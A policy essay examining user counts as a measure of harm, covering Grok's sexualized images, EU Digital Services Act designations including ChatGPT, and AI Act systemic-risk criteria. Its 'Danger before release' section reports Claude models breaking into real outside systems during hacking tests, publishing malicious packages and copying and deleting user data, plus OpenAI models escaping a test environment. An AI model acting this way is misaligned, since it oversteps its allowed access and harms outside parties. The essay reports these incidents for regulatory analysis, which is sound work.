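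Grok's reach made the harm on X larger and more public. By one academic count, a leading forum for fake pornography held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok posted about 40 times as many sexualized images in nine days, often directly under the woman's own photograph. But many of those images showed women in bikinis, and the average forum video was probably more explicit. Grok's popularity also didn't create the ability to make a fake nude of an ex-girlfriend, since people could already get one from a small site.

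Grok's large audience also made it easier to control, because one company could change it for everyone, whereas shutting down 181 sites is much harder. On December 2, 2026, the EU banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The text of the ban, reproduced in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), sets no minimum number of users. Nine of the ten leading sites were still online that day, and Mantzarlis's *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026) reported that most of the biggest were accessible in at least two EU countries.

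Regulators can still use reach to choose where to intervene. The ten largest sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study got 25% of their visits from ordinary search results and 3.6% from social media, with YouTube and X sending the most. A few search engines, app stores and social networks could therefore cut off many visitors. The European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of these tools.

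### Danger before release

A model can cause harm even when it has no public users. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises, which the company runs as safety tests before releasing a model. Each model was told it had no internet access, but an outside partner's misconfigured test environment left the connection open.

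| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realized they were real |
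| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

Seven test runs produced all of this, and in each a single copy of a model worked for between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That is about one run in 69 million, but most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking. A fairer denominator would be the number of hacking exercises with an open internet connection, which must be far smaller.

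In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three cases. The company then considered these cases closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models were also reasoning in a biased way and taking reckless risks to finish their tasks. When it recreated the Mythos 5 situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

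Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the partner had isolated the test environment from the internet. It also says the safeguards on the released Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, but the tests ran without such safeguards. In this respect the models were more dangerous before release, and a regulator who waited for them to gain users would have missed that period.

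Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, also reported unauthorized actions by Mythos 5, in a test where the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

### Restricted and specialized models

In 2026, AI companies also offered some models with strong hacking abilities only to selected partners. A model that finds security holes can help a software company fix them, but it can also help a criminal use them first. A user count would rank such a model below a moderately popular app that could do far less harm.

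Criminals apparently target AI models even when few people use them. The Russian-speaking operation that attacked about 30 AI companies tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, but all of them failed. Other groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and programs for trusted customers. Every partner with access therefore gives thieves another place to try, even if all its staff are honest.

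Anthropic found no malicious use of its Fable and Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, except for one case of illicit distillation (training another model on a model's outputs). The safeguards may have worked, attackers may have had less access to those models, or the company may have failed to detect some misuse.

Specialized biological models could also enable severe harm despite having few users. Researchers train them on data such as genetic sequences or protein structures and use them for work such as designing medicines. Such a model might have 3,000 users, nearly all of them scientists with good intentions. Its harm potential depends on whether it could help a rare malicious user make something dangerous that they couldn't make otherwise, and on whether that person has the laboratory skills to use its output.

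A biological model may add little danger if few people have the laboratory skills to make what it designs. But for people who already have those skills, a specialized model could be far more useful than a chatbot with a million times as many users. Developers often let people download such models, so the official user count may miss these skilled users. A regulator would learn more from expert tests of what the model can do and from the rules on who may have it than from the user count.

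### When few users are a safety measure

A system can have few users because its developer knows it is dangerous. If developers restrict their most dangerous models, some systems with very few users will have unusually high harm potential per user. But the restriction also reduces the harm those systems do. For example, a model might cause $10 billion in expected damage if anyone could use it, but $10 million if only 100 vetted partners could.

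When a model has only 100 users, a regulator should ask why, and then test whether the access controls work. Ignoring the model because it has few users would mean trusting the restriction without checking it, while treating it like a public model would punish the developer for being careful.

Wider release makes misuse more likely because it raises the chance that some user is an attacker. Suppose one person in 10 million is able and willing to use a particular model to cause a disaster, and users are a random sample of the population.

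| Users | Expected attackers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 10 | More than 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 100 | Practically 100% |

If one attacker is enough to cause the worst outcome, growth from 10,000 to 10 million users raises the risk enormously, but growth from 100 million to a billion barely changes it. If each attacker does separate damage, growth from 100 million to a billion still multiplies the harm by ten. The number of users at which the risk levels off depends on how rare such attackers are, which nobody knows. Users also aren't a random sample. Attackers seek out capable models, so the first 10,000 people to join a public service may include more of them than the table suggests, while a vetted group should include fewer.

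The damage a faulty release does also depends on its reach. If X had first offered Grok's image editing to 1% of its users, and they had behaved like everyone else, Grok would have posted about 18,000 sexualized images of women in those nine days instead of 1.8 million. The number would probably have been lower still, because people copied requests they saw others make. Eighteen thousand is still a lot of images, but X could have found and fixed the fault before the other 99% of its users got the tool.

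## The EU's 45-million-user threshold and the designation of ChatGPT

The EU's Digital Services Act, the 2022 law that requires X to assess its own risks, covers companies that carry, store or publish other people's content. Its heaviest duties apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU. In August 2026, the European Commission, which enforces those duties, decided that ChatGPT is subject to them.

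### How a service becomes "very large"

Every online platform and search engine in the EU must, at least once every six months, publish its average monthly number of users over the previous six months. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), a user is anyone who engages with the service at least once in the month, even just by seeing or hearing its content. Sellers on a marketplace count too, but the owners of websites that appear in search results do not. Companies should avoid counting someone twice for using both the app and the website if they can, and they may leave out bots. The law doesn't require them to track individuals to do this.

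The Commission can ask how a company calculated its user figure, and it has sometimes relied on data from outside firms instead of the company's number. If the service has 45 million users or more, the Commission designates it, and the extra duties begin four months later.

The threshold equals 10% of the EU's population. The Commission must adjust it if the population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level, but by October 2025 the population had grown by 2.7 million, or about 0.6%.

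In a case that Amazon brought, the General Court (2025), the EU's second-highest court, set out what designation requires:

| Duty | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Identify the systemic risks that its service creates |
| Mitigation | Change the service, its terms or its advertising to reduce those risks |
| Audit | Pay for an independent audit |
| Recommendations | Offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling the user |
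| Advertising | Publish a searchable archive of the ads it shows |
| Data access | Give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks |
| Compliance | Set up an internal compliance office and publish transparency reports |
| Fee | Help pay for the Commission's supervision |

A company that breaks these rules can face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The 45-million-user threshold works partly as the kind of first filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, since a company that finds no serious risks has little to mitigate. But that company must still pay for the audit, build the ad archive and change how it recommends content.

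Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites estimates that compliance costs a large platform between $150 million and €260 million a year. The higher figure would be almost €6 per user for a service with 45 million users, and about €0.70 per user for Google Search, which has 364 million. That figure can't apply to every designated service, because Wikipedia is designated and the nonprofit that runs it has a budget of roughly $200 million a year.

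### Why lawmakers tied systemic risk to size

The Act's preamble bases the duties on reach. Very large services influence public debate, trade and the way people get information, so their risks can have a disproportionate impact once a significant share of the population uses them. Lawmakers also thought that failures at these companies could affect people in many countries and be hard to detect. The Commission's impact assessment described the largest platforms as de facto public spaces, and the memorandum accompanying its proposal said they could absorb the additional burden.

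"Systemic" here refers mainly to how many people a risk could affect. A fault that harms one user in 10,000 would harm 4,500 people on a service with 45 million users and 45 people on a service with 450,000, though the danger to each user is the same. Reach is therefore part of what the Act means by systemic risk as well as a proxy for it. The rule is easy to defend because a service with 45 million users can always affect many people at once, but it does not measure how likely or severe the harm is.

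The Commission had considered judging each platform's effect on society and the economy instead. It decided that a case-by-case approach would be slower and costlier and would create legal uncertainty. Britain's Online Safety Act, by contrast, uses both a service's size and what it lets people do.

A simple user count lets the European Commission designate platforms quickly. The online marketplace Temu opened in the EU in April 2023, and the Commission designated it about a year later, before it reported 93.7 million monthly users. Shein began letting other traders sell on its site in June 2023, reported 108 million users in February 2024 and was designated two months later. The Commission's *Application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), an official review of the threshold, treats both cases as evidence that the process works. They are good evidence of its speed, since officials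 would probably have taken much longer to weigh each company's effect on society.

### Zalando's 30 million or 83 million users

Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, sells its own stock alongside goods from outside sellers. Legally, it is an online platform only because of the outside sellers, since a shop that lists only its own products doesn't publish anyone else's information. Zalando argued that about 30 million people should be counted, based on the value of the outside sellers' sales. The Commission counted everyone who used the site, more than 83 million people.

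The General Court upheld the Commission's designation of Zalando in September 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025). Where Zalando and an outside seller offered the same product, customers saw a single page and learned who the seller was only after choosing details such as size. Zalando couldn't tell which visitors had seen outside sellers' information, so the Commission could assume that all of them had.

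Zalando's estimate was probably too low, because a customer can look at ten products from outside sellers and then buy one from Zalando. But the court didn't find that 83 million people had seen outside sellers' products. It allowed the Commission to use the highest figure because Zalando couldn't provide a better one.

That rule is sensible for a regulator, since the alternative would reward companies for keeping poor records. It also means that a company's user count can change when only its records do. If Zalando redesigned its pages and could prove that only 40 million people saw outside sellers' products, it would fall below the threshold with the same goods on sale to the same customers.

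Zalando also argued that it poses no systemic risk because it selects what appears on its site, according to MLex's *Zalando to challenge EU court ruling upholding VLOP status under DSA* (2025). The General Court replied that a marketplace of this size can expose a significant part of the EU's population to dangerous or illegal products. Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, in November 2025. Among other things, it disputes how the General Court presumed that users had seen outside sellers' information, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026).

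### Amazon's argument that shops are different

Amazon agreed that its store had more than 45 million users but challenged the rule itself. It argued that online shops can't create systemic risk because, unlike banks, they don't form a connected system. The General Court answered that the Act covers risks to society as a whole, and that a single shop can create one if it affects a large enough part of the population.

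Amazon also said that the advertisements and reviews on its site are mostly about products, so they pose little danger to elections or public health. The court pointed to Amazon's own advertising rules, which ban political campaigning and false claims, and which Amazon would have little need for if there were no risk of people posting such content.

Amazon's best argument was that dangerous and counterfeit goods are more common on small marketplaces, because large ones protect their reputations. This is a claim about harm rates, and it could be true even if large marketplaces cause more harm in total. Suppose 1 million people each buy one item from a small marketplace where 1% of items are dangerous, and 100 million each buy one from a large marketplace where 0.1% are. The small marketplace sells 10,000 dangerous items and the large one sells 100,000. But 50 such small marketplaces would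 together sell 500,000, and each would be far below the threshold.

The court reasoned that even if Amazon's checks had worked well so far, a platform of its size could still expose a great many people to illegal goods in the future. It therefore didn't need to decide whether Amazon was right about small marketplaces.

Amazon suggested replacing the rule with qualitative criteria or a simple presumption, which would presumably let a company try to prove it is harmless. The court accepted the Commission's view, which Amazon had not disputed, that qualitative criteria would have been slower and costlier. Using them would have delayed the duties and taken staff away from enforcing them.

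The judges dismissed Amazon's case in November 2025, but their ruling is weak evidence of how well user numbers predict harm. EU courts overturn this kind of legislative choice only if it is manifestly inappropriate, and a rule can pass that test even if it misclassifies many services. Amazon has appealed, as Tar reported in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations* (2026).

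### Meta, TikTok and one way of counting

The number of users also affects how much each company pays for supervision. In 2023, the Commission set the fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok using a common method based on data from outside firms. Meta and TikTok disputed the resulting user numbers.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), the General Court annulled the fee decisions in September 2025 because the Commission had put its counting method in an annex to each company's bill instead of adopting it as a general rule. The judges found nothing wrong with the duty to pay, and they kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after the judgments became final so that the Commission could adopt the rule.

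The court accepted the use of outside data. It also held that the number of active users must mean the same thing throughout the Act (de la Vega, 2025, *General Court annuls implementing decisions determining the supervisory fee*). If an outside firm estimated that a service had 43 million users and the company reported 47 million, the Commission couldn't simply use the low figure for the fee and the high one for designation. A single binding method would make services easier to compare, but the Commission's 2023 guidance only answered practical questions about the count.

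### How ChatGPT crossed the threshold

OpenAI publishes EU user numbers only for ChatGPT's web search features. The first two figures below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

| Reporting period ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
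| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The latest figure is equal to about 41% of the EU's population.

A six-month average understates the current number of users of a fast-growing service. For example, if ChatGPT search had averaged 41.3 million users while growing by 5 million a month, it would have gone from 28.8 million users in the first month to 53.8 million in the last. It would then have had more than 45 million users for two months while its official figure was below the threshold.

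In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The latest official figure for EU users was then 41.3 million, below the 45-million threshold, so OpenAI had no duty under the Act to assess the update's systemic risks before releasing it.

OpenAI first reported a figure above the threshold in October 2025. The Commission designated ChatGPT ten months later, on August 31, 2026, whereas Shein's designation took two months. ChatGPT's numbers were not in doubt, but the Commission had to decide whether the Act applied to it. A spokesperson said language models had to be analyzed "case-by-case", according to GDN Online, and the Commission was still assessing the question in late April 2026.

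ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, though some news reports gave earlier dates. The delay shows that regulators can apply a user count only as quickly as the legal category it belongs to.

### Whether a chatbot is a search engine

Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* explains that the Act defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and "returns results in any format". ChatGPT fits most of this definition fairly well when it searches the web. It takes a question on any subject, looks through websites and gives an answer with links. Because the definition allows any format, the answer can be a paragraph instead of a list, and Google now writes summaries too.

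Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT can count as a search engine even though it can't see every website. Publishers can block it, but they can also block Google, which indexes only about 400 billion of the web's trillions of documents. Lorente and Gardhouse also cite the preamble of the EU's AI Act, which describes chatbots that search the web as a possible kind of search engine.

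The harder legal problem is that the Act covers only intermediaries, meaning services that pass on or store information from other people. Some legal scholars have argued that ChatGPT can't fall under the Act's category for services that store users' information, because the model writes the answers itself. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that ChatGPT stores users' prompts, and that users implicitly ask it to, since they expect to return to old conversations. This is a strained reading of a request, because most people who ask a chatbot for a recipe are not thinking about storage. But the same could be said of people who search Google, which the Act clearly covers.

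They also argue that ChatGPT is partly an online platform. Paying users can build custom versions of the chatbot, called GPTs, and publish them for others to use, much as people publish videos on YouTube. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPTs have passed 45 million users in the EU. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" but designated it only as a search engine.

The case for treating ChatGPT as a search engine is much weaker when it answers without searching. Lorente and Gardhouse say that a trained model retrieves knowledge from its parameters in a way that resembles looking it up in an index, so all ChatGPT users should count toward the threshold. But people also use ChatGPT to rewrite cover letters or talk about a divorce, and calling that a search of all websites would make the word "search" nearly meaningless.

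The dispute may matter little for the user count. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries. If each query had that chance independently, someone who sent five in a month would have a 95% chance of using search at least once and so counting as a search user. Real use is less even, since some people rarely ask about anything current. But most regular users probably count already, so it matters more which of their conversations the duties cover.

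### Whether the duties cover ordinary chat

The Commission's announcement names ChatGPT without separating search from chat. According to the announcement, the Commission can also examine the functions behind the service and "any related system". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, regard the scope as unsettled. They point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging. The Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 based on the 51.7 million people who use Channels, its public broadcasting feature, according to PPC Land (2026).

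The distinction would be hard to apply to ChatGPT. Suppose a user asks about the side effects of an antidepressant, and ChatGPT searches the web before answering. The user then writes that life no longer seems worth living, and ChatGPT replies without searching. A narrow reading of the designation would cover the first answer and exclude the second, though a mistake in the second would be far more dangerous.

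Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function could qualify as a related system, whose risks OpenAI would have to assess along with those of search. This is probably the best reading, because the same model decides when to search and writes the answers either way, so a fault in its training would affect both functions. The Zalando ruling may be an obstacle, since the court counted all of Zalando's visitors but still held that the company's own retail business wasn't a platform. OpenAI could argue that chat without search is outside the definition too, even if nearly everyone who chats also searches.

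The answer will decide whether the Act covers some of ChatGPT's most serious harms:

| Risk named in the Act | What it could mean for ChatGPT | Mostly search or chat? |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Instructions for fraud or making weapons | Chat |
| Fundamental rights | Biased answers, or less traffic to news sites | Both |
| Elections, civic debate and public security | Wrong voting information or covert persuasion | Both |
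| Health, minors, well-being and gender-based violence | Bad medical advice, or encouraging a user's delusions | Both, though delusions mostly in chat |

The risk to news traffic is the one most clearly tied to search. Verfassungsblog cites research finding that people click through to websites 95.7% less often from AI chatbots than from traditional search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the risk assessment should cover which publishers ChatGPT cites, because the Act lists media pluralism among the fundamental rights at stake.

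The duties apply to ChatGPT as a service, not to the model behind it. If a bank builds a customer service chatbot on OpenAI's API, the bank's customers don't count as ChatGPT users, and ChatGPT's auditors have no reason to examine the bank's product. The EU's AI Act sets the duties for the model. OpenAI's risk assessment could still cover some people who never use ChatGPT, such as job applicants whose résumés a manager pastes into it, because discrimination is a risk to fundamental rights.

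Google's Gemini app has a large worldwide audience, but it was not among the 28 services on the Commission's list in August 2026. Its absence doesn't mean that it is safer than the services listed.

### Services just under the threshold

Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, was designated on the same day as ChatGPT, with 46.6 million reported EU users. A count 4% lower would have put it below the threshold. The pornography site XNXX was designated with exactly 45 million. Stripchat, another pornography site, lost its designation in May 2025, and its extra duties ended four months later. A drop in the number of adults visiting such a site does not make it less dangerous for the children who reach it.

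Telegram, a messaging app with large public channels, reported about 41 million monthly EU users in early 2024. Later that year it said only that it had significantly fewer than 45 million EU users, while claiming more than 900 million worldwide. In August 2024, French authorities arrested its founder, Pavel Durov, in an investigation into crimes committed through the app, including drug trafficking and the spread of child sexual abuse material.

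If Telegram's count of 41 million had missed one user in ten, the true number would have been about 45.6 million, just above the threshold. The Act counts users of the public parts of a service, such as Telegram's channels. Telegram is in the best position to know how many people read them, but it also has the most to gain from a low number. The Commission can require a service to explain how it counted its users, but Telegram was still not on the list of designated services in August 2026.

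Counting only EU users makes sense for an EU law, but it can hide how much a service matters in one place. Facebook had roughly 20 million users in Myanmar in 2018, less than half the EU threshold. In August 2017, the army began a campaign there that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators estimated that at least 10,000 people died, and found that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred in a country where, for most users, it was the internet. Facebook had employed very few moderators who could read Burmese, and later acknowledged that it hadn't done enough.

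Facebook's 20 million users in Myanmar were well over a third of the population. A threshold of 10% of the population would have been about 5.3 million, and Facebook had nearly four times that many. The share of the population that Facebook reached was a much better warning than the absolute number, though no one could have learned of the shortage of moderators or the army's intentions from either figure.

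A social network that everyone in Poland used would still be below the EU's threshold, because only Germany, France, Italy and Spain have more than 45 million people. Amazon argued in court that some risks, such as those to elections, are national. The judges replied that the EU has a democratic process too, and that a platform in one country is less likely to create risk across the whole union. This is true but doesn't address the harm to a single country's election.

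In Malta, a national threshold of 10% of the population would be about 56,000 people, so many ordinary websites would have to pay for audits. A higher threshold, such as half the population, would cover the dominant network in a small country without including so many ordinary sites.

### Whether designation has reduced harm

In late 2025, EU regulators published their first overview of the systemic risks that very large services had reported. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes it as mostly a summary of what companies and outside groups had already said. Companies acknowledged that users might see sexual content involving children. Marketplaces reported illegal medicines, toys and cosmetics. X found that abuse led some of its users to censor themselves.

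These admissions are useful because a company that has described a danger in writing can't easily claim later that it didn't know about it. But Scott notes that regulators still depended on the companies to flag problems. A company can also leave out its newest and riskiest product, as X did with Grok.

Data access for researchers should eventually provide an independent check. It has started slowly in Germany, where researchers withdrew six of the eight applications that the national regulator received by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land.

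The Commission has issued about €870 million in fines under the Act, as Hajdari reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*:

| Company | Date | Fine | Main failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2025 | €120 million | Advertising archive and other transparency failures |
| Temu | May 2026 | €200 million | Didn't properly assess the risks of illegal products |
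| AliExpress | July 2026 | €550 million | Didn't curb sales of illegal and counterfeit goods |

Temu was fined about two years after its designation and three years after it opened in the EU. Its user count qualified it for designation quickly, but proving that its risk assessment was inadequate took most of the time. A much smaller marketplace selling the same dangerous toys would not have had to produce such an assessment.

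The fines show that the Commission can find and punish bad risk assessments. Whether fewer people now receive dangerous products is unknown, because nobody has published a comparison of harm before and after designation. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret. Reddit, for example, restricted chat and personalized advertising for its younger teenage users in the EU two months before its designation, citing EU law. A before-and-after comparison would miss changes that companies make in anticipation of designation, and it might credit designation with changes that the Act's general rules would have caused anyway.

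The effect of designation is easiest to test on marketplaces, because inspectors can buy products and check them. Suppose they bought 500 toys every six months from each of several marketplaces above and below the threshold. If the share of unsafe toys fell from 20% to 10% on newly designated marketplaces and from 20% to 18% on the others, designation might explain 8 percentage points of the improvement. This would measure harm rather than paperwork, but the comparison would be rough because few marketplaces have close to 45 million users.

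The Commission concluded in a November 2025 review that the threshold was well calibrated. It cited as evidence that services above 45 million users had come under supervision quickly and in larger numbers than expected. This evidence can't show whether the threshold is in the right place, because the Commission didn't examine a sample of services below it. It would have reached the same conclusion even if a service with 20 million users did as much damage as one with 60 million.

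The next full evaluation of the Act is due by November 17, 2027, and the Commission has said that generative AI may lead it to reconsider whether its categories still fit. The Commission may have little public evidence about ChatGPT by then. The first group of very large services published their risk assessments and audits about 19 months after designation, and on that schedule ChatGPT's would appear around spring 2028.

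## User counts in AI laws

The EU's AI Act, which covers the models behind services such as ChatGPT, gives the number of users a smaller role than the Digital Services Act does. Wide use is one of several reasons the European Commission can give for classifying a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk, the most heavily regulated class.

### Two routes into the systemic-risk class

The developer of a model in this class must evaluate it, partly by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the systemic risks it poses. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or ask it to withdraw a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Officials prefer to discuss compliance with a developer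 before using these powers.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model can be classified as having systemic risk in two ways. First, it qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model doesn't belong in the class. Second, the Commission can designate a model, sometimes after a warning from a panel of scientists, if it finds that the model is about as capable as the leading ones or has a comparable impact.

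Under this second route, the Commission must consider seven criteria listed in Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. Five concern the model itself, including its training data, its test results and how independently it can act. The other two concern its reach, namely whether that reach gives it a high impact on the EU market and how many registered end users it has. The Act presumes a high impact once a developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

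Under the EU AI Act, a model with 10,000 business users isn't automatically classified as having systemic risk. Reaching that number creates a presumption that settles only one criterion, and the Commission must still weigh the rest and issue a decision. Annex XIII sets no threshold for end users, so even 200 million of them would trigger no presumption.

The Commission appears not to have designated any model on reach alone. In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that an internal document gave low priority to further rules on the criteria for designation. *Article 52* (European Commission) requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the class, so a designation based on reach should eventually become public.

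Officials have also had little need for this route. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the compute threshold within months. The strongest models from large companies therefore tend to enter the class through training compute, however many people use them. Reach would matter most for a cheaper model with a huge audience, such as the light version a company offers for free. The European Commission accepts in its published answers that a model below the compute threshold may pose systemic risk through its reach.

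### Ten thousand business users

The figure of 10,000 also appears in the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 EU competition law for powerful platforms that it calls gatekeepers. The AI Act's preamble doesn't explain why its drafters chose the same number, and the two laws use it very differently:

| | Digital Markets Act | AI Act, Annex XIII |
|---|---|---|
| Business users in the EU | 10,000 active during the year | 10,000 registered |
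| End users in the EU | 45 million a month | No number |
| Duration | Three years in a row | No minimum |
| Company size | €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion | Not a criterion |
| Result | The company is presumed to be a gatekeeper | The model is presumed to have a high market impact |

The Digital Markets Act is about market power. The business users it counts are mostly sellers, advertisers and app makers who need a platform to reach their customers. If 10,000 merchants depend on one marketplace and it doubles its fees, most of them can't easily leave. The other conditions in the table help show that the dependence is real and lasting.

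Many businesses that rent an AI model can quickly switch to a rival's, which limits their dependence on it. The threshold of 10,000 business users in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act would be about 0.03% of the EU's more than 30 million businesses, and the Annex does not distinguish between online shops and hospitals.

The words "made available to" create another problem. Suppose a cloud company has 50,000 registered business customers in the EU and adds an obscure general-purpose model to the hundred they can already call. On a literal reading, the model passes the test on its first day, before anybody has tried it. A popular open-weight model could fail the test because companies can download it without registering.

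The threshold changes little for the major developers. OpenAI says its models reach more than two million businesses worldwide. If only 1% of these were in the EU, it would have 20,000 there, twice the required number, though perhaps not for every model. The presumption might make a difference for a small developer whose model spreads through business software, but only if the Commission chose to use it.

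### Risks that come from popularity itself

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues asked why a regulator should care about a model's reach if the model isn't especially capable. They looked for risks that exist only because many people use the same model, and concluded that these come mainly from bias.

A chatbot influences what its users read about a subject and how they see it. It might argue against regulating AI whenever somebody asks, use gender stereotypes in stories, or treat American customs as normal everywhere. Each conversation has a tiny effect, but the same bias repeated across millions of people could change what a society believes. An old or cheap model can do this as easily as an advanced one.

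Röttger and colleagues think the risks from reach are probably less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, because reach alone can't plausibly cause a catastrophe. But researchers disagree about whether and when dangerous capabilities will do serious harm, whereas the risks from reach are "almost certainly materialising right now". They arise even without malicious users, when people use a model as its developer intended.

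Popular models almost certainly have biases, but it is less clear that biased answers change people's minds. People can ignore a chatbot, argue with it or hear the opposite from friends, and they may rarely ask it about politics. Experiments are needed to find out whether the harm is already happening.

### Whether chatbots shift opinions

Several large experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested this on political questions:

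| Experiment | People | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher, Feng and colleagues, *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*, 2025 | 299 Americans | One session with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot | People moved toward the chatbot's bias, even against their own party's views |
| Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, 2025 | About 6,000 in the US, Canada and Poland | One conversation with a chatbot arguing for a candidate | Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved about 10 |
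| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, 2025 | 76,977 in Britain | One conversation, with 19 models and 707 issues | Clear shifts, of which 36% to 42% remained a month later |
| Velez and colleagues, 2026 | 3,160 | Eight weeks with a chatbot that sometimes argued covertly | About 1 point, too noisy to rule out zero |

The studies by Lin and Hackenburg show that a chatbot can change minds when it is used to persuade. They are weak evidence for the danger Röttger and colleagues describe, in which a biased model has no persuasive goal and the user isn't there to discuss politics. The experiment by Fisher and colleagues is closer to that situation because its biased chatbots helped people with a task, but it was small and lasted only one session.

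Velez and colleagues ran the most realistic test and found a near-zero effect, which is the best reason to doubt that ordinary use is already changing public opinion much. But they tested only one policy, and a model with a consistent slant on many subjects would have more chances to influence its users.

Very small effects are also hard to detect. Suppose a model's bias moves 0.2% of its users from one side of an issue to the other. Among 50 million voters, that is 100,000 people, enough to change the winner of a close election. An experiment that surveyed people once would need about a million people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift that small. Surveying the same people before and after would cut the number, but probably only to a few hundred thousand. So an effect large enough to matter politically could have gone undetected in every experiment so far.

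The total effect on a national vote also depends on whether rival chatbots have the same slant. If two chatbots with equal audiences have opposite slants, their effects roughly cancel out, though each may still mislead its own users. If they have the same slant, the effects add up, and the user count for either one understates the problem.

Work by Hackenburg and colleagues supports the claim that a model doesn't have to be at the frontier to be persuasive. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by up to 27%. Both had more effect than making the model larger. A small open model they trained for persuasion was about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

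On this evidence, "almost certainly" is too strong for changes in political opinion. The phrase may be reasonable for smaller harms, such as a stereotyped story or a wrong answer about the climate, but none of these experiments measured those harms or the slow cultural effects that Röttger and colleagues also fear. Their judgment that harms from bias are less severe than harms from dangerous capabilities looks sound.

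### A definition that points back to capability

The AI Act may not let the Commission act on risks that come only from a model's reach, even if those risks are real. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of their actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

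Read strictly, this makes reach a reason why a capable model might matter, and excludes a weak model however many people use it. The preamble contains support for and against this reading. Recital 110 says that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". Recital 111 first attributes systemic risks to particularly high capabilities, but the same sentence says that a model should count as presenting them if it has such capabilities or if its reach gives it a significant impact on the market.

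A developer whose model the Commission designated on reach alone would have a good case in court, because the definition is part of the binding text and a recital can't override it. The Commission could reply that Article 51 mentions equivalent capabilities *or* impact, and that "impact" would be pointless if high capability were always necessary. It could also cite the 10,000-user presumption, which would otherwise have very little effect.

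Using reach to settle borderline cases would be safer. If a model falls slightly short of the compute threshold but performs nearly as well as the leading models, a large audience could justify designating it. This reading is consistent with the definition and gives the two reach criteria some purpose. It wouldn't help with a popular but mediocre model, the case Röttger and colleagues had in mind.

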